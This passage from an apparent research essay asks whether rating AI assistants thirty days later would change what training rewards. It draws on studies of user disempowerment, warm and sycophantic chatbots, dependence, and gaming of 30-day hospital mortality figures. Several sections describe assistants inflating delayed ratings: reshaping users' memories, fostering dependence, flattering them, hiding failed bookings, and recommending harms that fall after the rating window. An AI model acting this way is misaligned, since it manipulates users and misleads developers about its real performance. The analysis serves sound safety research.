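It's also unclear whether the peak-end effect lasts for thirty days. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites research in which peaks and ends predicted ratings made soon after an event but mattered less as time passed. The change came somewhere between three and seven weeks, after which people relied more on general knowledge about the event than on specific moments. The paper also cites a study of ordinary days in which the average feeling over the day was the best predictor and endings hardly mattered. But *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences* recounts an experiment with film clips in which a longer delay made no difference. On balance, the peak-end rule probably applies poorly to a month of ordinary work. But if people do come to rely on general knowledge,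 an assistant that has spent weeks describing the job as a success may have influenced that knowledge too.

### Beliefs that users don't regret

Evidence from real conversations suggests which of these influences a later rating would correct. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call situational disempowerment, in which a person has inaccurate beliefs, makes value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or acts against their own values. A transcript seldom shows whether this has happened, so they mainly measured the potential for it.

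| Potential for | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The assistant validates questionable beliefs or gives biased information | The assistant confirms delusions or makes things up |
| Distorted value judgments | The user regularly asks the assistant to judge right and wrong | The user systematically hands over moral judgment |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

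A small model first screened out conversations with no relevant content, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, and severe potential was rarer for the other two types. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The assistant risked distorting beliefs more often by agreeing too readily with what the user already thought than by inventing facts.

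Sharma and colleagues also used the model to check conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm for signs that the harm had occurred. Signs that users had adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048% of all the conversations, and signs that they had acted against their values appeared in 0.018%. The researchers consider these figures lower bounds, because users who regret following advice may never return to say so.

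The ratings came from a separate set of about 564,000 conversations, from October 2024 to November 2025, in which users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Of these ratings, 79.8% were positive. For each of the three types, the rate was higher in conversations with moderate or severe potential. This fits the usual complaint about immediate ratings, that people like answers that may be bad for them.

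The results were different when there were signs of actual harm. The approval rate was well below the baseline if users had acted against their values or adopted value judgments that weren't their own, but above it if they had adopted false beliefs. In a typical case of regret, a user sent a partner or relative a message the assistant had drafted, then came back to the conversation and said the message hadn't felt like their own. The users with false beliefs had sometimes acted on them too, for instance by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators, but most still held the beliefs and expressed no regret.

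This makes some of the thumbs accidental hindsight ratings, since the users who came back had already seen what happened. It suggests that later ratings would help with bad actions whose results users recognise as bad, but would help less with false beliefs, because users also rely on those beliefs to interpret the outcome. Suppose the assistant agreed with a user that their old manager was secretly plotting to get rid of them, and the user took a new job to escape. Thirty days later, nothing in the new office contradicts this story, and the user may be grateful for the warning. If the assistant keeps agreeing, the belief might even grow stronger during a longer wait. In most groups of conversations with the potential to distort users' beliefs, that potential grew as the conversation went on.

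The contrast partly results from how the researchers identified the cases. Sharma and colleagues point out that the signs of harmful action often included expressions of regret, which helps explain the low ratings. The signs of false beliefs probably had the opposite effect, since they included statements such as "you've opened my eyes", and a user who has just written that is likely to click thumbs-up. If a user discovered weeks later that the belief was false and never reopened the conversation, the researchers would not see any regret.

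The data are also observational. Users chose whether to rate, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The analysis treated each conversation separately, so it couldn't follow users over time. People inclined to adopt a conspiracy theory may also give more generous ratings. The findings therefore don't show that false beliefs raise ratings, let alone that they would raise delayed ratings. They do include real examples of people who acted on a false belief, sometimes with serious consequences, and remained satisfied.

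### From susceptible people to a trained policy

The experiments on expectations, false memories and pain show that people can be influenced in this way, but not that a trained policy would discover how to do it. Researchers chose the influence in advance, so no policy had to find it by trying different answers and receiving ratings.

A policy could learn to recast events only if it did so by chance in some conversations and users gave higher scores weeks later as a result. If recasting raised ratings by a fifth of a standard deviation, as the milder ending did for patients, a clean comparison of two groups would need about 400 ratings in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A large company could collect that many in a day. The effect would be harder to detect in training, because many of the policy's other habits vary at the same time.

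Hiding failures has the strongest evidence from training. Models trained by Williams and colleagues learned to conceal failed bookings, a clear case of deceptive inflation, although simulated users gave the ratings during the conversation. A test by Sharma and colleagues points the other way. They had Claude Opus 4.5 generate 3,600 conversations that invited disempowering answers, and kept the 360 most likely to draw them out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and the researchers selected among these using a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering answers, even though users tend to approve of such conversations. That reward model did not predict delayed ratings, so the result shows only that when users like a kind of influence, this doesn't automatically create strong pressure to produce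 it.

Lowering expectations is probably the easiest of the remaining habits for a policy to learn, because it only takes a slightly more pessimistic sentence in the original answer. Shifting credit or retelling the month's events is possible only if the user comes back before giving the rating, and works better if the assistant remembers earlier conversations.

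## Fostering dependence

A user who talks to the same assistant every evening for a month may come to depend on it. That dependence can raise the thirty-day score even if the advice gets no better, because it changes what the user compares the assistant with and how much they would mind losing it. In trials lasting several weeks, some chatbots made people more attached without improving their well-being. Whether that attachment would raise a later rating depends largely on which question users are asked.

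### Why a dependent user might give a higher score

Suppose the user in the new job asks the assistant to draft every awkward email and plan every meeting with the manager. Before long, the user may stop asking anyone else for advice. The user would then have nothing to compare the assistant's advice with, and wouldn't notice when a former colleague's would have been better.

The user may also get out of practice, which makes each answer worth more. Write $v$ for how well the user's work goes with the assistant and $f$ for how well it would go without it. If users rate the difference that the assistant makes, then

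$$\text{rating} \propto v - f$$

and the score can rise because $v$ went up or because $f$ went down. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | With the assistant ($v$) | Without it ($f$) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Later, if the assistant has improved | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Later, if the user is out of practice | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Later, if the user is out of practice and the assistant has got worse | 6 | 3 | 3 |

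In the last row, the user's work goes worse than it did at the start, but the assistant makes more difference than before. A user who rated how the work was going would give a lower score, so the problem arises only if people judge the assistant by how much worse they would do without it. Most people won't lose a skill in thirty days, so the problem is a bigger concern if the company waits a year to ask.

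Attachment can raise the score even if the user has no particular opinion of the advice. Someone who looks forward to the evening conversation may give a 5 out of fondness. After hundreds of messages, a low score also means admitting that a long habit was a mistake, and people may avoid that by deciding that the advice was good. The experiments on post-choice justification make this plausible, but they involved single choices, and no chatbot trial appears to have tested whether the same happens with a habit.

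### Reliance that an assistant has earned

People also rely on things because they work. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. The researchers don't count this loss of skill as disempowering, because it doesn't stop the person from seeing the world accurately or acting on their own values. They also don't treat deferring to someone else's judgment as a problem in itself.

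Their scale for reliance runs from habitual checking, which they call mild, through distress when the assistant is unavailable, to being unable to get through the day without it. In the more serious conversations with Claude, users often consulted it compulsively, and some asked whether to shower or eat first. Some dismissed other help, saying that their family wouldn't be useful or that years of therapy had failed. Others avoided people even though Claude recommended seeking support. Someone reading a transcript can't tell whether the family really was unhelpful, and so can't judge whether the reliance was reasonable.

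Experiments could come closer to an answer:

| Test | Result if the reliance is deserved | Result if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Take the assistant away for a while | The user copes about as well as people who never had it | The user copes worse than people who never had it |
| Show the user unlabelled answers from several sources | The user still prefers the assistant's | The preference shrinks or disappears |
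| Have new users rate the same answers | They rate them about as highly as long-term users do | They rate them lower |
| Make the answers worse | The user relies on them less | The user relies on them as much as before |

High ratings alone can't separate the two cases, and none of these tests is conclusive by itself. The GPS user would fail the first one, and long-term users may rate the same answers higher because they have learned how to use them. Researchers would also have to assign heavy use at random, since people who choose to use the assistant heavily differ from those who don't.

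### A month with a warm or cold chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed experiment on attachment. The experiment builds on a distinction in addiction research between liking something (enjoying it) and wanting it (being driven to seek it out). The two usually go together, but people sometimes keep wanting things they enjoy less and less.

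To vary how friendly a chatbot was, the team used a steering vector. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents the text as lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer to shift the model's behaviour. If $h$ stands for the original activations and $v$ now stands for the vector, the model continues from

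$$h + \lambda v$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength and direction of the shift. The team trained the vector on pairs of responses, one that sought a relationship with the user and one that avoided it. Adding the vector made the first kind more likely, and subtracting it made the second kind more likely.

They applied it to Llama-3.1-70B at five settings, from −1 to +1. The positive settings made the chatbot warm, with jokes, displays of emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the relationship. The negative settings made it cold and formal, and zero left it unchanged. The team preferred this method to written instructions partly because participants couldn't undo it. When simulated users asked the chatbot to act more like a tool or a close friend, the steered model's style hardly changed, while models given only written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point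 scale.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a setting, a topic type (emotional and personal matters, or UK policy) and a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions a month later.

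Participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 after every conversation. After the first, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones more. Participants did not rate the warm versions as significantly more helpful, and that did not change over the month.

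Wanting, by contrast, rose over the month. Every Friday, participants said how far they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement rose for everyone, but it rose faster among people using a warm version and was six points higher on average for them. They also rated themselves about six points more likely to seek companionship from AI in future. A single session had no such effect a month later.

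The team then tested whether people were attached enough to take time to say goodbye to the chatbot. They told participants that the servers would shut down, then let them either say goodbye or finish at once, for the same pay. In the month-long trial, 44% said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were twice as high as after a single session. But the warm versions as a group did not get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones, because people also tended to say goodbye to the coldest version.

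None of this detectably improved people's emotional or social health. The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact into one score for emotional health and one for social health. The difference between warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, and a non-significant 0.04 for social health. Warm versions improved people's mood during conversations, but this benefit faded over the month.

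Kirk and colleagues also classified participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell. In 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, a pattern they describe as a signal of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person will show this pattern. The classification uses only the direction of each trend, so the 23% includes people whose feelings barely changed and is not a rate of addiction.

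The trial has other limits. It compared chatbots with one another and with a single session, so it can't show how participants would have fared without any chatbot. Making the model warmer also made it more sycophantic on a standard test, so some of the attachment may have come from being agreed with. The researchers also paid the participants and assigned their chatbots, so the participants had no long habit of their own to defend, as a real user might.

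### Enjoying an assistant or missing it

The trial suggests that a company could get quite different results from a delayed rating depending on how it worded the question.

| What the question asks about | Average lead of the warm versions (out of 100) | What happened to the lead over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot is | 7.4 | Fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it is | 0.2, not significant | No significant change |
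| Whether the user feels understood and connected | 10.3 | Fell |
| Whether the user is sad that the conversations are over | 6.0 | Rose |
| Whether the user will seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 | Measured only before and after the month |

If a company had asked how engaging the assistant was, waiting a month would have cut the reward for warmth by almost two-thirds. Training would still have favoured warmth, because the warm versions were still ahead, but other qualities would have counted for more. A question about helpfulness would have given warmth no clear advantage at either date. A question about missing the assistant would have rewarded warmth, and more strongly later in the month.

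In this trial, asking "How much would you miss this assistant?" would have favoured the versions that people were growing tired of and that had not improved their health. The question may look like a better measure of lasting value than "Did you enjoy talking to it?", since people usually miss things that were good for them. Counting return visits, as OpenAI does, probably has a similar weakness, because it measures what people seek out and not what they gain from it.

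These are inferences, because participants rated each day's conversation on the same day and never looked back at earlier advice. The rise in sadness also came mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Users of a commercial assistant wouldn't face that loss after thirty days, so the trial may overstate how fast attachment grows.

In the job-offer example, the question about how good the advice was is closest to the helpfulness question. This is reassuring only if helpfulness ratings are hard to inflate, and another trial suggests they aren't.

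### Agreement that doesn't lose its appeal

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial in which 1,364 Americans either had no chatbot or discussed personal matters every other day with one of three versions of a chatbot. The sycophantic version affirmed their views, the neutral one gave several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one offered counterarguments.

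Throughout the trial, people rated the sycophantic version as more helpful and more understanding than the other two, and said they were more likely to act on its advice. They felt increasingly understood by it over the three weeks, and this feeling grew faster than with the neutral version, although the chatbot remembered nothing between conversations. Later ratings of helpfulness would therefore still have favoured the sycophantic version.

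This differs from the trial by Kirk and colleagues, where the appeal of warmth faded and warmth hardly affected helpfulness ratings. This may be because people tire of a chatbot's jokes and personal remarks sooner than they tire of hearing that they are right. But participants in this study had about half as many conversations as those in Kirk's trial, so the appeal of agreement might have faded with more conversations.

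The trial also gives some evidence that a chatbot can make other sources of advice seem worse. On a seven-point scale, people who had used the neutral version felt 0.56 points less understood by the chatbot than by other people. For people who had used the sycophantic version, the gap was only 0.13. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70) and almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. Over the three weeks, they came to see their relationships differently but did not spend less time with other people.

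In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a problem with a chatbot and then said what they expected from talking about it with someone close to them. After using the sycophantic version, people expected being understood to take more effort, and they felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough. Both effects were small. But in the job-offer example, a user who feels that way might not call the friend who used to work at the new company, and so might never hear advice that would make the assistant's answer look poor.

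In the last experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely than others to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging version were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. A rating question about which version understood the user best would probably help the sycophantic version more than a question about which gave the most objective advice.

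### Five days with a personalised assistant

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Google DeepMind that tested whether an assistant is more likely to make users dependent if it remembers them. Participants discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire that all participants had filled in beforehand, and the control group's received no information about them. The analysis covers the 992 people who finished all five sessions and passed at least one attention check.

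In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot each day, found it more competent and useful, and said they were more willing to take its advice. Personalisation made little difference to most of this. The two personalised groups felt no closer to the chatbot than the control group did, and they didn't regret sharing information any more than it did. After the first session, they were less willing than the control group to take the chatbot's advice, perhaps because a chatbot that seemed to know them felt intrusive, but this gap later narrowed.

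The control group's results matter most for delayed ratings. Their chatbot had no memory and couldn't adapt to them, but they still found it more useful as the days went by. Dependence would explain this, but so would learning to ask better questions or getting more interesting topics later in the week. In their month-long trial, Kirk and colleagues found no general rise in helpfulness ratings, so the increase may be an early effect that soon levels off. They also found that memory had little effect on attachment.

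Akbulut and colleagues tried to measure excessive reliance directly by asking participants to accept or reject the chatbot's suggested uses for a household object, some of which were impossible. Personalisation did not make people accept more of the impossible uses. Participants whose chatbot had memory accepted more of the plausible ones, but this result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple tests. So there is no good evidence that personalisation made people less critical.

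After the five days, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking acquaintances, friends or experts. The researchers report that comfort with asking people fell in the control and memory groups but not in the questionnaire group. They suspect that a chatbot working from a file of facts seems more like a machine, and so a less natural substitute for a person. Every participant used a chatbot, though, so the trial can't show that using one caused the fall.

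### People who use a chatbot heavily

Outside experiments, people choose how much to use an assistant, and the heaviest users are probably the most likely to become dependent. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The study randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

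People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and socialising less, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so a break-up during the month, for example, might have made someone lonelier and led them to use ChatGPT more. Most people also showed little sign of dependence, with an average of 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

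With time spent held constant, users of ChatGPT's warmer, engaging voice were less emotionally dependent than users of text. But they also spent longer using it, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4, so holding time constant may hide part of the voice's effect. Among heavy users, those who discussed impersonal topics were more dependent than those who could choose any topic. An assistant may therefore be able to make people dependent without intimate conversations, even people who use it mainly for work emails.

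Fang and colleagues' study had no group without a chatbot, and it lasted a month, which is a short time for a habit to form. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with AI characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used it more intensively at first were more likely to still be using it, relied on it more for companionship and told it more about themselves. Those who were heavily engaged a year later spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being.

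Zhang and colleagues interpret this as chatbots displacing human company, but they measured time with other people and final well-being in the same survey, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from others and turned to chatbots. The indirect effects were also very small, at about 0.02 standard deviations. The randomised trial by Ibrahim and colleagues found no fall in time spent with others, but it lasted three weeks, and an effect might appear over a year. The survey provides stronger evidence that engagement lasts. A delayed survey is most likely to reach users who keep coming back, and they may include both the best served and the most dependent.

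### An app that people used regularly and benefited from

Regular use can also be good for people. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Flourish, a well-being app with a chatbot, on 486 students at three American colleges. For six weeks, half had the app and instructions to use it at least twice a week, and half were on a waiting list. The first group used it on about three and a half days a week.

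By the end, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those on the waiting list, by 0.33 standard deviations. Their loneliness had fallen faster, and their sense of belonging and resilience had improved more. Mindfulness and general flourishing held steady among app users but declined among students on the waiting list. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly.

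Some of the benefit may have come from receiving any help, since the waiting-list group got none. Most of the significant results were only just significant, and the study measured many outcomes. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third advises it and owns shares, although researchers without such ties ran recruitment and data collection. The results are encouraging but need an independent replication that compares the app with another app or activity.

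The main difference between Flourish and the warm chatbots in the trial by Kirk and colleagues is that Flourish encourages activities such as paying someone a compliment or having a meaningful conversation. Cachia and colleagues suspect that these contacts helped reduce loneliness. In the earlier formula, such an app might raise $f$, the user's ability to manage without it. If users rated only the difference the app made, it could get lower ratings for teaching them to need it less. But Flourish also rewards regular use with badges and streaks, so habit-building features alone don't show that the habit is harmful.

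### How easily a policy could learn it

In all these trials, researchers chose the chatbot's behaviour rather than training a model on people's later ratings. Warmth would probably be easier for a policy to learn than most other ways of influencing a later score, because it can appear in every reply. Thirty friendly conversations all push the same score in the same direction, whereas a misleading remark about the second week at work has to come at the right time. Eroding a user's skills would be much harder to learn from a thirty-day score, because little of the effect would appear by then.

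Assistants may already be moving in this direction without delayed ratings. Kirk and colleagues had a language model score 100 chatbots released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour, and found that scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. They suggest that training on short-term preferences may be responsible, though the trend alone can't show this.

The typical 2025 model was about as warm as the trial's Llama model would be at a warmth setting of 0.28. Enjoyment and attachment both peaked at around 0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. A policy trained on either kind of question would therefore probably become somewhat warmer than the typical 2025 model, but not extremely affectionate.

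## Harms that the later rating never records

A user who feels no attachment to the assistant and remembers the month accurately can still give a misleading score. The thirty-day question can't capture a problem that starts on day 60, harm to a former colleague, or the experience of a user who never answers.

### How much a window can miss

Liang and colleagues give an upper limit for what a rater loses by stopping early. Write $r_t$ for how well things go for the user on day $t$ after the decision. The user's utility is then a discounted sum:

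$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number just below 1, which makes each day count slightly less than the day before. A rating on day $N$ can cover the terms up to $t = N$ and misses the rest. Suppose no day can be better than $r_{\max}$ or worse than $r_{\min}$. Two pieces of advice differ most after the window if one leads to $r_{\max}$ every day and the other to $r_{\min}$, so the difference that the rating misses is at most

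$$\sum_{t=N+1}^{\infty} \gamma^t\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min}) = \frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1 - \gamma}$$

Starting the sum at day 0 instead gives $(r_{\max} - r_{\min})/(1 - \gamma)$, the largest total difference that any two pieces of advice could make. Dividing the first amount by this one gives $\gamma^{N+1}$, the share of that largest total that a window of $N$ days can miss.

| Rating window | Share it can miss if $\gamma = 0.99$ | Share it can miss if $\gamma = 0.999$ |
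|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 73% | 97% |
| 90 days | 40% | 91% |
| One year | 2.5% | 69% |

The right-hand column is probably more realistic for a job offer. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a day 69 days away counts only half as much as today, and few people discount the future that steeply when choosing a job. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a day's weight takes almost two years to fall by half. A company that wanted to miss no more than 10% would then have to wait more than six years for its rating.

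The same arithmetic gives the shortest window that can settle which of two pieces of advice was better. The window can contain at most $1 - \gamma^{N+1}$ of the largest possible total, which leaves $\gamma^{N+1}$ for later events. If the later share is larger, later events could reverse even the clearest result. The window therefore has to last at least 69 days with the first discount factor, or about 693 days with the second, before even the clearest result is certain to stand.

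All these figures describe the worst case, in which one user has the best possible day every day after the rating and the other has the worst. The first month in a job is usually a fair guide to the next few, since a manager who shouts in the second week will probably still shout in the sixth month. How much a real rating window misses depends on how often the later months differ from the first, which can't be calculated from the formula.

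### Neglect and displacement

Training can fail to discourage harm that comes after the window in two ways. The first is neglect, where the harm has no effect on the score. Suppose the contract for the new job forbids the user to work for a competitor for a year after leaving. The clause may matter in three years, but it makes no difference to the first month. If mentioning it doesn't change the thirty-day score, training neither rewards nor penalises the assistant for leaving it out.

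Suppose the user needs money for the move, and the assistant recommends a loan with no repayments for 60 days and a high interest rate after that. On day 30, the user has a comfortable flat and hasn't paid anything yet, so the score goes up. This is displacement, where a single act raises the score inside the window and leaves the user worse off afterwards.

The table compares them with a harm that starts early. The numbers are invented.

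| What the assistant does | Effect on the user up to day 30 | Effect after day 30 | Total effect | What training does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the contract clause | 0 | −5 | −5 | Nothing |
| Recommends the loan | +1 | −5 | −4 | Rewards it |
| Recommends a job with a bad manager | −1 | −5 | −6 | Penalises it |

Training rewards only displacement, even though the loan does slightly less harm here than the missing warning. Training penalises the bad manager, even though the rating covers only a sixth of the damage. A short rating window can therefore discourage a long-lasting harm if it begins early enough for the user to notice.

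Under pure neglect, the assistant tends to keep whatever habit it had before. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model helps preserve that habit, so an assistant that already warned users about contract clauses might well continue. But pure neglect may be uncommon. A warning could worry the user for a few weeks and slightly lower the score, and training would then reward the assistant for leaving the warning out.

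With a longer wait, users experience some of the postponed harm before they rate the advice, as they do with clickbait. If the company asked on day 90, the user would have made the first payments on the loan and might rate the advice poorly. But advice to take a loan with no repayments for 120 days would still score well.

### Deaths around the thirtieth day

Government agencies and insurers have long judged American hospitals partly by how many patients die within 30 days of surgery. Critics suspect that some doctors keep dying patients on life support until day 30 and only then discuss withdrawing it, which would be a clear case of displacement. The *CSAC Memo* (2015) from the National Quality Forum, which endorses quality measures for American healthcare, mentions such anecdotes. The developers of the measures left it to hospital ethics committees to identify and prevent the practice.

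Maxwell, Wong and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Changes in Survival after Cardiac Surgery Are Associated with the Thirty-Day Mortality Benchmark*, looked for signs that measuring deaths within thirty days of surgery affects when patients die. From 595,089 hospital admissions for major heart surgery between 2005 and 2009, they estimated the risk of dying in hospital on each day after the operation and used a statistical method to find the days on which the trend changed. It changed around day 6, which plausibly separates routine recoveries from complicated ones, and around day 30, when deaths rose abruptly for no clear medical reason. The researchers suggested that doctors might be responding to the measure, but said further studies would have to establish the cause.

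The 95% confidence interval for the second change runs from day 20 to day 35, so the rise may have started well before anyone could have gained by waiting. The data also leave out patients once they go home. Those still in hospital after a month are few and very ill, and their risk of dying could change for many reasons.

In *Using a National Representative Sample to Evaluate the Integrity of the 30-Day…*, Qiu, Freundlich and colleagues (2019) searched more widely and found no sign that staff were postponing deaths past day 30. They analysed 1,725,291 surgical admissions to 158 hospitals in 2010 and 2011, reasoning that postponement should make the death rate higher on days 31 to 35 than on days 26 to 30. No hospital had a statistically significant increase, and the combined survival curve showed no dramatic drop around day 30.

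However, their test of individual hospitals was very weak. Because they tested so many hospitals, they required a p-value of 0.00029 or less. If the test compared five daily death rates with five others, as their description suggests, the lowest possible exact p-value was about 0.004, so no hospital could have passed, however sharply deaths rose. The combined curve is better evidence, but it covers every kind of surgery, so it might not show a modest rise in deaths among heart patients.

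Qiu and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by May Hua and colleagues, which is closer to Maxwell's. It examined bypass patients in Massachusetts and New York, where hospitals' results are public, and found no increase in deaths immediately after day 30. On this evidence, it is reasonable to suspect that deaths are being postponed, but nobody has confirmed it.

A measure can avoid the thirty-day boundary by counting every death in hospital, however long after the operation, so that doctors gain nothing by waiting for day 30. The memo from the National Quality Forum quotes a description of one such measure. But the boundary then becomes the day the patient leaves, and deaths may shift past it. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a review of research on publishing hospitals' results, describes a study by Baker and colleagues in which deaths in hospital fell for most conditions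 after publication began, while deaths soon after discharge rose.

Hospitals that sent dying patients home sooner would produce this pattern, but so would a general move towards shorter stays. Deaths within 30 days fell for heart failure and obstructive lung disease, though they rose for stroke, so not every death had simply moved from before discharge to after it. Of the 22 studies of mortality in the review, 12 found that publication had a good effect and only one found a bad effect, so a measure may still improve care overall even if some hospitals game it.

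A window can also miss deaths without any gaming. *Validity and significance of 30‐day mortality rate as a quality indicator* examined seven types of cancer surgery using a nationwide Japanese database. A 30-day window captured only 38.7% of surgery-related deaths after removal of the oesophagus and 53.3% after removal of the right side of the colon. It took 120 to 150 days to capture 90%. The factors associated with early deaths also differed from those associated with later ones, so success in preventing early deaths doesn't guarantee success in preventing later ones.

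Early deaths are sometimes a good enough guide. Mittel, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied heart bypass operations in New York and report their finding in the title, *Use of 90-day mortality does not change assessment of hospital quality*. A short window can miss many deaths and still give the right comparison if the hospitals that do well early also do well later. Ratings of advice might often work like this too, so the worst-case percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts.

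Survival to day 30 is also a crude measure. A letter in the National Quality Forum's *Measure 2558 Appeals Letters* objects that it gives equal credit for vastly different outcomes and overlooks patients who don't want to live just until day 30. In *Treat the patient or the data point?*, Maxwell urged hospitals to record how long patients take to recover and how fully they do. A score from 1 to 5 can reflect more than survival can, but it also misses harm that comes later to a user who is content on day 30.

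### Professors and the next course

Universities have a similar problem with course evaluations, which students usually complete before they find out how well the course has prepared them for the next one. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) compared evaluations with later results at the United States Air Force Academy. The academy is unusually suitable for this because it assigns students to professors at random and requires everyone to take further courses in mathematics, science and engineering, whether or not the first one went well.

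The data cover 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007. All professors of introductory calculus used the same syllabus and exams. They divided the marking by question, so a lenient professor couldn't do much to raise their own students' marks. Carrell and West estimated how much each professor improved students' results in calculus and, separately, in the later courses that required it. They then ranked the professors on both estimates and on their evaluations.

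| Rankings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Student evaluations and results in calculus | 0.36 |
| Student evaluations and results in later courses | −0.31 |
| Results in calculus and results in later courses | −0.68 |

Students gave better evaluations to professors who raised their calculus marks and worse ones to professors who prepared them well for later courses. The professor who ranked last for students' results in later courses ranked sixth in the evaluations and seventh for calculus results.

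The calculus exam was a real outcome that didn't depend on anyone's opinion, but like the evaluations, it favoured the wrong professors because it came too early. By analogy, showing users the outcome of their decision may not be enough if they see only its first stage.

Students of less experienced professors did better in calculus and worse afterwards. Carrell and West can only speculate about the cause. Professors saw the exam in advance, and the less experienced ones may have taught more closely to it, while the experienced ones may have covered more and given students a deeper understanding. If so, an hour of exam practice is a case of displacement, because it raises the calculus mark but takes time from what students will need later.

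The effects were small, though. A professor who was one standard deviation better improved students' results by about 5% of a standard deviation, in calculus or in later courses. The conflict between the two effects is also less certain than the rankings suggest. Carrell and West found a negative but not statistically significant covariance between them, and their estimates imply a correlation of only about −0.15. In an earlier version of the paper, they made a weaker claim about evaluations. They reported that, across all subjects, evaluations were "poor predictors" of later achievement, which could mean only that evaluations carried little information about it.

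No one asked the students to rate their calculus professors again after the later courses. A second rating might have corrected the first, but only if students could tell which of their difficulties in, say, aeronautical engineering came from how their professor had taught calculus.

### How far a policy resembles a surgeon

Surgeons and professors know how others judge them and can plan around it. A policy learns by selection, so it has to produce the helpful-looking act by chance before training can reward it. It could easily recommend a loan with late repayments by chance, because the recommendation takes a single sentence and some loans happen to have that schedule. It is unlikely to manage a patient's death around a date by chance, because that is much more elaborate, though a model that understood its rating scheme could plan it.

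The evidence also doesn't show that a measure changed anyone's behaviour. Maxwell and colleagues found a pattern but did not prove its cause. Carrell and West compared professors but did not test whether any had changed their teaching to get better evaluations. Their study shows that an early score and a later result can conflict, which is necessary for displacement but doesn't prove it.

In other ways, a policy may be more exposed than a surgeon to the pressure of a rating. A surgeon who thinks about delaying a death must also consider the family, the law and professional ethics, and one patient barely changes a hospital's figures. Training adjusts a policy directly towards its reward, over a very large number of conversations. A developer can add other rewards for safety and honesty, but training weighs these against the rating.

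A delayed rating exists only for people whom the company asks and who reply. Records of deaths and exam marks are more complete, because hospitals record what happened to every patient, except for deaths after discharge, and the academy has marks for everyone who takes a course.

### People whom nobody asks

A delayed rating still comes from the user, so a cost to anyone else affects it only if the user learns of the cost and cares about it. Suppose a user could start a new job on either of two dates and has no preference, but one date would leave the old team short of staff in its busiest month. The user will give the same score whichever date the assistant suggests, so training on that score doesn't teach the assistant to consider the team.

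An assistant can displace harm onto other people as well as to a later time. While preparing the user for the interview, it might help them present a colleague's project as their own. If this is worth +1 to the user and −3 to the colleague, it does harm overall but raises the score. If a rival employer then isn't interested in the colleague, the colleague may never find out why.

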